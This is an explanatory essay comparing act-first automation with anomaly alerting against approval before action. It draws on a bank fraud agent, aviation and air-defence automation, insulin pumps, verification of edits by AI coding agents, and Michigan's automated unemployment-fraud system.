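# Anomaly alerting after automated actions: when to let AI act first and notify people afterwards

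## What it means to act first and notify afterwards

Anomaly alerting after automated actions is a way of supervising software that acts without waiting for permission. Other software checks each action and its results afterwards, and alerts a person only when something looks unusual or harmful. The alternative is to make the system wait for a person's approval before it acts. Engineers faced this choice in steel mills, airliners and air traffic control long before it came up for AI agents. These agents are programs that use a language model to choose steps and then carry them out through other software, such as sending an email, changing a file or moving money.

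Thieves take over bank accounts by stealing a customer's password or talking the customer into giving up a login code, then change the contact details and transfer the money out. Suppose a bank runs an AI agent that monitors logins, new devices and payments at all hours, and locks every account it classifies as taken over. The lock blocks all logins and payments, which shuts the thief out, perhaps before the transfer. If the agent has misclassified the account, the rightful owner finds that their card is declined or their rent has not been paid.

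The bank could require the agent to propose each lock and wait for a fraud analyst to agree, which is approval before action. It could also use an act-first design, in which the agent locks the account immediately and tells the analyst afterwards, if at all. Which design does less damage depends largely on how fast thieves move and how often the agent errs. An act-first design can send no alerts, a notice for every lock, or anomaly alerts, which go out only when a detector finds an action or its results unusual or harmful.

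### The scale of automation

The usual vocabulary for these arrangements comes from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate remote-controlled submersibles and set out a ten-level scale for dividing a decision between a person and a computer. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated it in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), and theirs is the form that later writers tend to copy. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At levels 2 to 4 it lists all the options, narrows them to a few, or suggests one, and the person still does the acting. From level 5 upwards the computer acts:

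- Level 5: the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. The agent names an account, and the lock takes effect when an analyst agrees.
- Level 6: the computer allows the person a restricted time to veto before it acts. The agent announces a lock and applies it two minutes later unless an analyst objects. Those two minutes are a veto window.
- Level 7: the computer acts, then always informs the person. Every lock produces a notice.
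- Level 8: the computer acts and informs the person only if asked. Analysts can look up the day's locks, but nothing arrives unprompted.
- Level 9: the computer acts and informs the person only if it decides to.
- Level 10: the computer decides everything and ignores the person.

Approval and the veto window look alike on a screen, but when no analyst is there, the lock goes ahead only under the veto window.

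Anomaly alerting belongs at level 9, where software takes the action and also selects which actions a person hears about. An analyst who is notified of every lock might spot a pattern that no programmer thought to look for, such as a run of locks on customers who have just moved house. Under anomaly alerting, the analyst would miss that pattern unless the detector happened to cover it. A night without alerts may mean that every lock was correct, or that the detector has stopped working. Most banks would keep the full record available to anyone who asked for it, so a real system would combine levels 8 and 9, but people would still need a reason to ask.

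*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, restates the scale's ten levels in plain words and recommends that automation go no further than suggesting a preferred action for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk. It accepts high levels of automation for tasks with little uncertainty and risk. A bank that put account lockouts in the riskier class would have the agent name the account and an analyst apply the lock by hand, which is one level stricter than having the agent act after approval.

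### Consent and exception

Aviation has shorter terms for the same divide, management by consent and management by exception, which Billings (1991) distinguished in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA guide to cockpit design. Under management by consent, the automation works toward goals the pilots set but needs their agreement before each new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. His example is the Airbus A320, which will not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until a pilot enables it. Under management by exception, the automation does everything the mission requires unless the pilot objects. Flight management systems of the time could already fly a whole route this way, with pilots stepping in mostly when air traffic control changed the path, often during descent.

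Approval before action is management by consent. Management by exception covers the veto window and every level above it on the scale, because in all of them the action happens by default. Anomaly alerting fits management by exception imperfectly. Billings had in mind a pilot who watches the instruments and can follow the flight as it unfolds, though he conceded that even capable, motivated pilots get tired and lose concentration. The bank's analyst cannot follow the system's actions this way and learns of a lock only if the detector flags it.

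Billings leaned towards consent as a way to keep pilots involved, but he said it had to be informed, and he thought researchers still needed to find out how to stop it from becoming perfunctory. The same concern applies to any approval screen. He also expected pilots to resent and work around any task that existed only to prove they were still in the cockpit.

Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, trace management by exception to factory management around 1900. They quote Frederick Taylor, who in 1911 advised that a manager should see only condensed reports, after an assistant had gone over them and pointed out every departure from past averages, good or bad. In the 1970s engineers gave the assistant's job to a computer. Dekker and Woods argue that this transfer changes the work more than it appears to, because the criterion for calling the manager is now a threshold inside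 a device, which the device typically crosses too early or too late.

Their own study concerned a proposed system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and air traffic controllers would intervene only when there was trouble. Working controllers, pilots and dispatchers learned its rules and then worked together to resolve invented incidents. The controllers faced a double bind. Intervening early was hard to justify and added to their workload, but intervening late meant taking over a situation that was already deteriorating. Because the system did not exist, the study could identify this difficulty but not measure how often it would occur.

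Dekker and Woods also distinguish anomalies from exceptions, though the same alert can cover both. An anomaly is behaviour in the underlying process that departs from the standard or from expectation. An exception is a judgement about how well someone is handling that behaviour. Suppose the bank's agent normally locks 15 accounts an hour and one afternoon locks 400. A gang may be attacking the bank with a batch of stolen passwords, in which case the agent is handling an anomaly well and switching the agent off would be the worst response. Or the agent may be misreading ordinary customers' behaviour. A detector that counts locks will fire in both cases, but only the misreading is an exception that calls for a person to take over.

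### From the action to the repair

Between a wrong lock and a customer with a working account there are several steps, and each can fail on its own.

Alerting begins with a log that records every account lock, its time and the evidence for it. A detector uses the log to compute a measure of trouble, such as locks per hour or the share of locked-out customers who phone and pass an identity check. The phone-based measure is better evidence of wrong locks, but it comes later. In *GoEx*, a design for running the actions of AI agents, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) count this kind of delay among the main difficulties of giving language models real tasks, because further changes can be made on top of an error before anyone sees its effects.

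When the measure exceeds a threshold, the system sends a notification, which may be a line in a queue, an email, or a page (an urgent alert that calls a named person on duty at any hour). The recipient then triages the problem, working out whether it is real, how bad it could get and what to do first. The FAA standard separates diagnosis from prognosis at this stage, and it recommends that a warning system identify the first event in a series of related alarms, since that event can point to the cause. Triage is harder when the automation may already be correcting itself. Dekker and Woods recount a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors often let problems escalate because they were unsure how their intervention would interfere with the automatic correction.

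The next step is containment, which means stopping the system or limiting its reach so that the harm does not grow. For example, the analyst suspends the agent or caps it at ten locks an hour. Accounts that were wrongly locked stay locked until the repair step. The bank repairs what it can by reversing the action, such as by unlocking an account. Where reversal is impossible, it can offer compensation, a second action that offsets the first, such as refunding the late fee on a rent payment that bounced.

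This timeline, with invented figures, shows how the time is spent. An update to the bank's mobile app changes how phones identify themselves, and the agent starts classifying ordinary customers as thieves.

- 14:00: the agent applies the first wrong lock.
- 14:20: the count of locks crosses the threshold, and the system pages the analyst on duty.
- 14:32: the analyst acknowledges the page.
- 14:50: the analyst suspends the agent.
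- 17:00: staff unlock the last of the affected accounts.

The time to detect, from the first bad action to the alert, is 20 minutes. The time to acknowledge, from the alert until a person takes it up, is 12 minutes. The time to contain, counted here from the acknowledgement, is 18 minutes; some organisations count it from the first bad action, which would make it 50. The agent wrongly locks six accounts a minute, so 300 customers lose access before it stops. A detector twice as fast would have spared 60 of them. The analyst probably spends much of the 18 minutes deciding whether the surge is an attack, and a quicker decision would carry a greater risk of suspending an agent that was right. Some customers then wait more than two hours after containment to get their accounts back.

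### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

The bank uses two classifiers, and their errors are easy to confuse. The agent classifies accounts as taken over by thieves or not, and the anomaly detector classifies the agent's locks as normal-looking or wrong-looking. The terms here describe the anomaly detector.

Suppose the agent applies 10,000 locks in a month and 100 of them lock out rightful owners. The base rate, the share of all actions that are bad whether or not a detector flags them, is 1%. Suppose also that the detector flags 90% of the wrong locks and 5% of the correct ones.

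| | Wrong locks | Correct locks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alert | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The 10 wrong locks that raised no alert are misses, and the 495 alerts on correct locks are false alarms. Precision is the share of alerts that point to a real problem, here 90 out of 585, or about 15%. The detector catches nine in ten wrong locks, but an analyst who opens an alert will find nothing wrong about five times in six.

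If the agent improves so that only 10 of its 10,000 locks are wrong, the same detector flags 9 of those and about 500 correct locks, and its precision falls below 2%. As the agent gets better, each alert is less likely to indicate a wrong lock. The FAA standard states that even a very sensitive warning system produces mostly false alarms when the event is rare enough, and it recommends telling users so. It also warns that designers who try to avoid every miss will probably get frequent false alarms, and that people ignore, mistrust or switch off alarms that are seldom true. Where to put the threshold depends on the base rate and on how much harm each kind of error does.

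The table also contains figures that the bank would not normally have. Analysts who work through the 585 alerts learn how many are true and how many are false alarms, but they learn nothing about the 9,415 locks that raised no alert. The bank discovers the 10 misses among those locks only when a customer complains or someone checks a sample. The table leaves out accounts that thieves control but the agent never locked. A detector that reads only the log of locks cannot find these failures to act, because the log has no record of them.

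### Three positions

The GoEx design is the most explicit early case for letting AI agents act first. Patil and colleagues argue that judging the result after an action has run ("post-facto validation") is often much easier than approving the action beforehand ("pre-facto validation"), because people find it hard to tell what code will do by reading it. They pair post-facto validation with an undo function and, for actions that can't be undone, with limits on the damage an agent can do. A person still looks at the outcomes, which puts the proposal near level 7. Anomaly alerting goes further and leaves most outcomes unread. Patil and colleagues also accept that whether an agent should act first depends on the task. A user might tolerate a pizza delivered to the wrong address but still refuse to give the agent access to a bank account.

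Designers often decide in advance which actions a system can take on its own. Billings reported that Douglas, the maker of the MD-11 airliner, declined to fully automate any task that would irreversibly affect the aircraft's ability to complete its mission. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, gives similar advice for AI agents: low-risk, reversible actions run on their own, medium-risk actions run while an operator is kept aware, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. AWS adds an automated filter so that reviewers see only the ambiguous cases. An account lock is hard to place in these tiers because the bank can lift it in seconds but can't undo the harm to a customer who was stranded abroad for a day without a working card.

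Three positions recur in this literature and in practice. One is to act first wherever people can undo or limit the damage, and to rely on alerts for the rest. Another is to require a person's approval before any action with serious consequences. The third is to have an automated check examine each action before it takes effect, pass the routine ones, block the forbidden ones and refer only the doubtful ones to a person. Supporters of these positions disagree partly about values, such as how much wrongly locking out one customer should count against letting another be robbed, but much of the dispute is about facts. They disagree about whether people who must approve every action catch the bad ones or approve them without checking, and whether anyone can reverse an action after the alert arrives. They also disagree about whether a detector with a sensible threshold can find rare or scattered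 failures without raising too many false alarms, and whether somebody will answer the alert and stop the system in time to prevent further harm.

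## The case for acting first when delay does harm

If a fraud analyst takes ten minutes to approve an account lock, the account stays open for those ten minutes, and a thief who is already logged in may take the money before the analyst has finished reading the request. People who favour acting first start from the harm that waiting can cause. Whoever makes software wait is responsible for what happens in the meantime, just as whoever lets it act is responsible for mistaken locks.

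The case for acting first depends on whether waiting for an analyst would do more harm than the errors the analyst would have stopped, given that monitoring will catch and repair some of those errors anyway. The agent doesn't need better judgement than the analyst, who might be right more often and still do more harm by being slow.

### A simple accounting model

Take one kind of action, and suppose that the bank runs the same logs, detectors and on-call staff whether or not anyone approves actions beforehand. The comparison needs four quantities:

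- p is the chance that the action is wrong.
- H is the harm, in dollars, that a wrong action does if it stands.
- B is the review catch rate, the share of wrong actions that a reviewer stops.
- D is the averted share, the part of the harm that detection, response and repair prevent after a wrong action has happened.

If the agent acts first, every wrong action goes ahead, and monitoring then prevents a share D of the harm. The expected harm per action is p × H × (1 − D), where p is the probability that the action is wrong and H is the harm a wrong action would do without monitoring.

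If a reviewer must approve actions first, only a share 1 − B of the wrong ones goes ahead, and monitoring works on those as before. The expected harm is then p × H × (1 − B) × (1 − D).

Subtracting the second amount from the first gives what review is worth per action:

p × H × B × (1 − D)

The last factor is easy to forget. The benefit of review doesn't include harm that monitoring would have averted anyway, so a bank that gets better at repairing mistaken locks has less reason to approve each one beforehand.

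The agent should act first when the harm from delay plus the losses from review, including the reviewer's time and the good actions the reviewer wrongly refuses, exceeds p × H × B × (1 − D). The table applies this rule to two cases with invented figures.

| | Account lock | Deletion of records |
|---|---|---|
| p | 5% | 1% |
| H | $200 | $100,000 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| What review is worth | $1.80 | $540 |
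| Cost of delay | $28.50 | $5 |
| Cost of reviewing | $2 | $31 |
| Cheaper design | Act first | Approval |

For the account lock, suppose that approval takes ten minutes and that in that time thieves empty 2% of the accounts they hold, taking $1,500 from each. Since 95% of the proposed locks are correct, the delay costs 0.95 × 0.02 × $1,500, or $28.50 per proposed lock. The analyst spends two minutes on each request, which costs $2 at $60 an hour. Even if the analyst never refuses a correct lock, review is worth only $1.80, less than the analyst's pay alone. A perfect analyst, with B at 1, would raise the value of review only to $3.

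In the deletion case, an agent clears out old customer records. A day's wait costs $5 in storage, half an hour of the reviewer's time costs $30, and occasionally refusing a good deletion adds about $1. Review is worth fifteen times the $36 total. The reviewer may catch a smaller share of bad deletions than the assumed 0.6 (B), but even if B is 0.136, review is worth about $122. It would pay for itself if the reviewer stopped at least one in 25 bad deletions.

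The first result reverses if many of the wrongly locked customers are travelling, so that H is $2,000 and a later unlock averts only 30% of the harm. Review is then worth $42, and the analyst should approve each lock before it takes effect.

The model also treats errors as independent, but they often come in batches. When an app update makes the agent misread hundreds of customers, an analyst who refuses the first few locks may stop the whole run, which makes review worth more than the formula gives. Review could also be worth less, if the wrong actions that a reviewer catches are the obvious ones that a detector would have caught too. An average is a poor guide where a single error could ruin the firm. A total in dollars also does not show who bears the losses. The bank may have to cover the thefts that a fast lock prevents, while the customer bears most of the harm from a wrong lock, so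 a bank that counted only its own losses would act first too readily.

### When to do nothing, ask or act

So far p has been fixed for each kind of action. Most classifiers produce an estimate for each case, so a system can act on strong evidence and hold back on weak. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz worked out where to set the thresholds. His test system, LookOut, was an add-on to Microsoft's email program Outlook that read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar with an appointment filled in.

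Horvitz considers four outcomes, since the user either wants the action or doesn't, and the system either acts or doesn't. He gives each a utility, a number for how good it is. With q for the probability that the action is wanted:

- Expected utility of acting = q × u(act, wanted) + (1 − q) × u(act, unwanted)
- Expected utility of not acting = q × u(don't act, wanted) + (1 − q) × u(don't act, unwanted)

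Plotted against q, these are two straight lines, and they cross at a threshold probability. Above the threshold the system should act. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for q gives:

threshold = cost of acting needlessly ÷ (cost of acting needlessly + cost of failing to act)

Each cost is the difference in utility between the right choice and the wrong one. In the bank's case, q is the probability that a thief has the account. A needless lock costs $60, because monitoring averts 70% of the $200 loss, and ignoring a real thief costs $1,500. The threshold is therefore 60 ÷ 1,560, or just under 4%. A bank that could only lock or do nothing should lock an account when q exceeds this threshold, even if a thief very probably does not have it.

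The agent can also ask before acting. Horvitz points out that asking is usually better than acting when the user doesn't want the action, and usually worse when the user would rather have had it done. Adding asking to the plot as a third line produces two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking and another between asking and acting. On the figures above, asking the analyst costs $32 if there is a thief ($30 in expected theft during the wait and $2 of the analyst's time) and $26 if there is not ($2 of the analyst's time and $24 from wrong locks that the analyst approves). The agent should then do nothing when the probability of a thief is below about 2%, ask when it is between 2% and 52%, and lock without asking when it is above 52%.

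The faster thieves work, the narrower the middle band in which the agent should ask first. If they emptied 20% of accounts during the ten-minute wait, the agent should lock without asking once the probability of theft reached about 10%. If they always finished before the analyst answered, asking would lose as much money as doing nothing and would also take up the analyst's time, so it would never be the best choice. The case for acting first is strongest when the harm would be complete before a person could reply.

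Two features of LookOut limit how far its calculation applies to the bank. Its users knew whether they wanted an appointment, so asking them resolved the uncertainty, whereas an analyst has to guess whether a customer is a thief. LookOut's errors also did little harm, because a user could close an unwanted calendar window. Horvitz tried to reduce that harm further. When LookOut couldn't work out a day and time, it opened the most relevant week of the calendar and left the rest to the user, on the principle that under uncertainty a system should do less but do it correctly. The bank's agent could similarly hold transfers to new payees and leave the customer's card working. A milder action does less harm when it is unnecessary, so the agent can take it without asking at a lower probability of theft.

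### Pulling an aircraft away from the ground

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or distracted, or because a hard turn has drained the blood from their brain. *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro's article in the US Air Force's *Airman* magazine, describes a student who passed out in an F-16 during a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity. The jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet while his instructor called on the radio for him to recover. He was less than four seconds from death when the aircraft's software rolled it upright and made it climb. The instructor could not tell at first whether the student had woken up or the software had taken over, and found out from the cockpit recording after the flight.

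The software, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. When a crash is imminent, an autopilot levels the wings, pulls up at 5 G and hands control back to the pilot. Two arrows on the pilot's display move toward each other as the automatic pull-up approaches, so a conscious pilot can pull up first.

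Earlier systems only sounded a warning. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, give three reasons why that was not enough: warnings were prone to false alarms, an unconscious pilot could not respond to them, and a conscious pilot might misread them or fly the wrong escape maneuver. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap*, reviewed whether light aircraft could carry similar software. They found from the military record that automatic recovery had reduced ground collisions significantly, while warnings had not reduced them enough.

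The designers required the system first to do no harm, then not to impede the pilot, and only then to avoid the ground. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide to open-source versions of the software, explains that pilots switch off a system that keeps interfering, which leaves them without protection, and that needless pull-ups can themselves disorient a pilot. The ranking also determines what the system does under uncertainty. For example, if the software cannot verify the readings from its orientation sensors, it disables its own access to the controls, because a pull-up based on a false reading could fly the aircraft into the ground.

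To find out what would count as interference, the developers had test pilots fly towards terrain in different conditions and pull up when they reached their own limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. According to Lyons and colleagues, this established the point after which pilots would no longer consider an automatic recovery a nuisance. The "nuisance budget" is the time between that point and the last moment when a full-strength pull-up would still clear the ground, and the software has to act within it. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so a pilot who hasn't is very probably in trouble. In the accounting model's terms, the designers made p small by having the software wait until almost the last moment.

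Testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, according to Shapiro. If the pull-ups were independent trials, the failure rate would be below about one in 550 with 95% confidence. They are better evidence that the manoeuvre works than that it never starts needlessly in ordinary flying. By 2016 more than 600 F-16s carried the system and the Air Force had confirmed its first saves. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a later count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014, and reports that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. That percentage began as a design target measured against past accidents. The saves are better evidence, though the Air Force both developed the system and counts the saves.

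Pilots can still switch Auto GCAS off or misuse it. Lyons and colleagues worried that some would fly more aggressively, believing it would always save them, or use the two arrows to judge how low they could go. Success in a fighter also doesn't guarantee success in other aircraft. A fighter has the thrust to escape by climbing straight ahead, but a light aircraft may have to turn left or right, so the software has to choose between manoeuvres. The civil version that LeClair and colleagues studied rarely interfered needlessly, but it had flown only 53 sorties, or about 61 hours.

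### Attacked computers and insulin pumps

Delay gives an intruder who has broken into one computer time to reach others, then steal data or encrypt files for ransom. Security software can isolate the first computer automatically by cutting every network connection except the one analysts use to inspect and release it. CrowdStrike, which sells such software, reported in its *2025 Global Threat Report* that criminal intruders in 2024 took an average of 48 minutes to move from the first computer to another, and that the fastest took 51 seconds. The company has a commercial interest in making intrusions seem urgent, and its figures cover only the intrusions it saw.

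Even taken at face value, these figures support acting first less uniformly than vendors tend to claim. A team that always answers a page within 15 minutes could approve the isolation of a machine in time in the average case. It would be too late against the fastest intruders, and nobody knows at the outset how fast an intruder will be. The harm from a mistake varies just as much. An employee whose laptop is wrongly isolated loses an hour's work, while wrongly isolating the server that holds a hospital's drug records could hurt patients. The model therefore supports automatic isolation for laptops. For critical servers, it supports automatic action only on much stronger evidence or with a milder measure, such as blocking one suspicious connection.

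People with type 1 diabetes must take insulin to control their blood sugar, and the problem is how many decisions this requires. A sensor under the skin takes a reading every five minutes, or 288 a day, many of them while the wearer is asleep. In automated insulin delivery, software uses each reading to raise, lower or stop the flow of insulin from a pump. The wearer still tells the system about meals, and alarms sound when blood sugar goes too low or too high.

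Brown and colleagues (2019) tested one such system in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*. They assigned 112 people to automated insulin delivery and 56 to a pump and sensor without it. The automated group's time with blood sugar in the target range rose from 61% to 71% of the day, while the other group's stayed at 59%. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. No one in either group had severe low blood sugar, but one person in the automated group developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition caused by too little insulin. Because the trial had only 168 participants, its evidence that control improved is much stronger than its evidence that rare harms are absent.

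An automatic insulin dose cannot be undone, so a rule that allowed only reversible actions without approval would forbid it. Automatic dosing works because each change is small, another reading follows within minutes, and the wearer can compensate for a moderate excess by eating sugar. Designers can get the same protection in other fields by dividing one large irreversible action into many small ones, as long as the system measures the effect of each before taking the next.

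### When the emergency is false

An urgent action can still be wrong, and a system can also misjudge the urgency. On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army crew in Kuwait was operating a Patriot battery, which uses radar and missiles to shoot down incoming weapons. The radar display showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The crew got no reply to an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The target was a British Tornado returning to base, and their missile killed both men on board.

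The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The criteria in the Patriot's computer covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado fitted them. Investigators thought the criteria should have matched the known Iraqi threat much more closely. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The Patriot battery lacked the codes for a second way of identifying friendly aircraft, and its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. If the Patriot crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

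People decided to fire on the Tornado, so it is an imperfect example of an act-first design. The crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their approval added little to the computer's classification. The later loss of a US Navy F-18 is a clearer example. After the Tornado, commanders kept the batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby so they could check again before any shot. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an army psychologist who had worked on the system for decades, describes what happened next. Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them, and the first available launcher fired automatically. There was no missile to hit, and the interceptor's seeker found the F-18, killing its pilot.

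Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the war hit friendly aircraft. The other nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, none of which did any damage. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged eight of those nine engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. But the nine missiles flew among some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Up to 60 Patriot batteries could together observe those flights millions of times, so even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen somewhere. The Board found that the largely automatic procedure suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for this war, and it recommended more control by operators.

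The Patriot losses expose a weakness in the accounting model. Delay does harm only if the emergency is real, which is why the bank's figure counted only the 95% of proposed locks that were correct. In the Tornado's case, one misclassification produced both the decision to fire and the one-minute deadline. Asking only whether there is time for review before the deadline assumes that the classification is correct, which is what the review is supposed to check.

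Supporters of acting first can reply that these deaths are evidence against broad, poorly tested automatic actions, and that systems should act first only when the action is narrow and well tested. Auto GCAS uses the aircraft's motion and a map to detect only whether it is about to hit the ground. It does nothing when its sensors disagree, and a mistaken pull-up usually delays the pilot by a few seconds. The Patriot's computer had to classify everything in a crowded sky as friend or enemy, it treated a missing reply as evidence of an enemy, and its action could not be reversed. Hawley traces the Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would have been few friendly aircraft to hit.

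Limiting automation to narrow actions can do harm, because some threats call for drastic action within seconds. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force required that it specifically authorise every Patriot launch. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time for that, so the rule effectively removed the Patriot from the war, and it was luck that Iraq had no more missiles to fire. He still thinks a high level of automation is necessary against a mass attack, because operators who tried to control each shot would be overwhelmed. A commander who accepts that argument should expect some friendly losses and should have a way to switch off the automatic mode once the mass attack is over.

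## The case for approval before action

The US Air Force's rule on Patriot launches gave up some protection against missiles to avoid more friendly losses. People who favour approval before action accept this kind of trade-off. They object that acting first relies on repair and alerts, which fail in predictable ways. Some harm cannot be repaired, some failures never raise an alert, and the person who receives an alert is often not the person who was harmed.

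### Harm that cannot be repaired

When nobody can reverse a wrong action, the averted share (D in the accounting model) depends on compensation, which works best for financial losses. If a rent payment bounces and the landlord lets the flat to someone else, refunding the late fee does not get the tenant's flat back.

Waiting also keeps options open. A reviewer who postpones a justified deletion of old records can still approve it the next day, but cannot postpone one that has already happened. This matters most when new information is likely to arrive soon, such as another department's reply about whether it needs the records. It matters much less when waiting also removes options, as when an aircraft is seconds from hitting the ground.

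In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required states to hold a hearing before stopping someone's welfare payments. A state could repay money it had wrongly withheld, but the recipient might have nothing to live on in the meantime. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court let the government stop disability benefits first and hold the full hearing afterwards. It weighed the private interest at stake, the risk of error and how far another safeguard would reduce it, and the burden on the government. These correspond roughly to H, to p and B, and to the cost of review. Disability benefits did not depend on poverty, and the decisions rested largely on medical reports, so the Court expected less hardship and fewer errors than in welfare cases.

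### Failures that raise no alert

Repair starts only when somebody notices a problem. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) distinguishes clean failures from silent ones in AI agents that run commands and edit code. In a clean failure, the action has no effect and the agent gets a signal it can respond to. In a silent failure, the action takes effect in the wrong place or the wrong way, and nothing reports an error.

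Suppose an agent reads a file and decides to replace lines 40 to 52, but a colleague adds a line at the top before the agent makes the edit. The agent overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. The edit produces no error message, so a detector that counts error messages misses it, and nobody has a reason to undo it. D is zero for this failure until someone notices it, and if nobody ever does, the value of review rises to p × H × B.

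Silent failures are dangerous and hard to measure because they produce no visible error. Althoubi specified the correct result of each action before any software ran it, then compared the actual result with it. He also built verifiers, programs that inspect an action before it takes effect and allow or block it. When the evidence is ambiguous, a verifier can abstain, which lets the action through without confirming that it is correct.

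This creates a trade-off between applicability and safety. Applicability is the share of actions that the verifier admits and that turn out correct. Safety is one minus the share of silent failures among the admitted actions. A verifier that refuses every action is perfectly safe but has zero applicability.

Althoubi shifted lines or changed the indentation in 224 Python files, then tested the tradeoff on 640 edits to them. The agent could identify the place to edit by line number or by quoting the code to replace.

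| Method of finding the place to edit | Correct edits | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |
| Quoted code, exact match | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quoted code, ignoring spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Quoted code, approximate match | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Robust-Apply, Althoubi's verifier | 51% | 0.01% |

Exact matching rejected most edits, while approximate matching let nearly all of them through but sometimes failed silently. When one edit changed several places, approximate matching failed silently 39% of the time. Robust-Apply accepts an approximate match only if it is very close and clearly better than the next best. It failed silently once in 8,320 trials. Its 51% success rate comes from a narrower set of trials, which covered only single edits.

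A second verifier checked 9,930 terminal commands, four-fifths of them invalid. It tested whether each command was well formed, whether the program existed and whether the program accepted the options. The first two tests caught half of the invalid commands and never flagged a valid one. When the third test was added, the best version caught 95.8% of the invalid commands but also flagged 7% of the valid ones. In real use, far fewer commands would be invalid. If one in a hundred were, only about 12% of the flagged commands would be invalid. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking a command only when it fails one of the first two tests, and warning the user when it fails the third.

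These results support checking before an action rather than after it, but they do not show that a person should do the checking. A human reviewer who saw only "replace lines 40 to 52" would probably miss the shifted line too, unless the approval screen displayed the text about to be deleted. A person is needed to judge whether an action is the right one, because the verifiers test only whether it can work as written and would pass a valid command that deleted the wrong customer's records. The tests also do not establish how often agents fail silently in practice, because Althoubi created the errors artificially and the only output from a real model, 42 commands and 9 edits, was all valid.

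### Michigan's automated fraud findings

An organisation that runs an automated system usually sends the alerts to its own staff, though the people its mistakes harm may be outsiders. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to find that people had obtained benefits by fraud, and to collect money from them. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020) sets out the procedure:

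- MiDAS compared benefit claims with the wages that employers reported. If they did not match, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire.
- If the claimant did not reply within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, the result was a finding of intentional fraud. Some answers led to the same finding even when the claimant denied any intent. The software had no means of assessing intent.
- MiDAS sent notices demanding the overpaid benefits and a penalty of two to four times that amount.
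- If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days and did not pay, MiDAS had the claimant's tax refunds diverted to the state. If that was not enough, the agency took money from the claimant's wages.

Many of the mismatches arose because the agency averaged people's pay over the whole quarter. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter, lost the job and truthfully claimed benefits for the rest. Averaging assigned $500 to every week, so the person appeared to be hiding wages while claiming benefits. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), this averaging accounted for 72% of the 6,872 findings reversed by then in that year's review.

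Claimants had 30 days to appeal, which was in effect a veto window, but it protected only those who knew about it. Many notices went to online accounts that claimants had stopped using when their benefits ended. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) recounts the case of Teddy Broe, who learned too late of a finding posted to such an account. The agency took his tax refunds in May 2015, then reversed the finding that November and returned the money. Grant Bauserman did object in time, but the agency still took his tax refund before concluding that he had been entitled to every payment.

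Kristen Mendyk, another claimant, had moved house, and the post office returned several of the agency's letters as undeliverable. This was a clear sign that the notices had failed, but the state went on taking her money, about $6,000 in all. She later admitted to having reported her wages incorrectly, so hers is not a simple case of a false accusation.

The agency had little reason to notice a problem, since an unanswered questionnaire closed a case and brought in money. Complaints could have served as a warning, but the plaintiffs in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2018) alleged that the agency left well over 90% of calls about appeals unanswered. According to a 2021 opinion from the same court, the director turned off the automatic findings 22 months after launch because staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. The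 next month, a federal official told her that an automated system was not allowed to make such findings.

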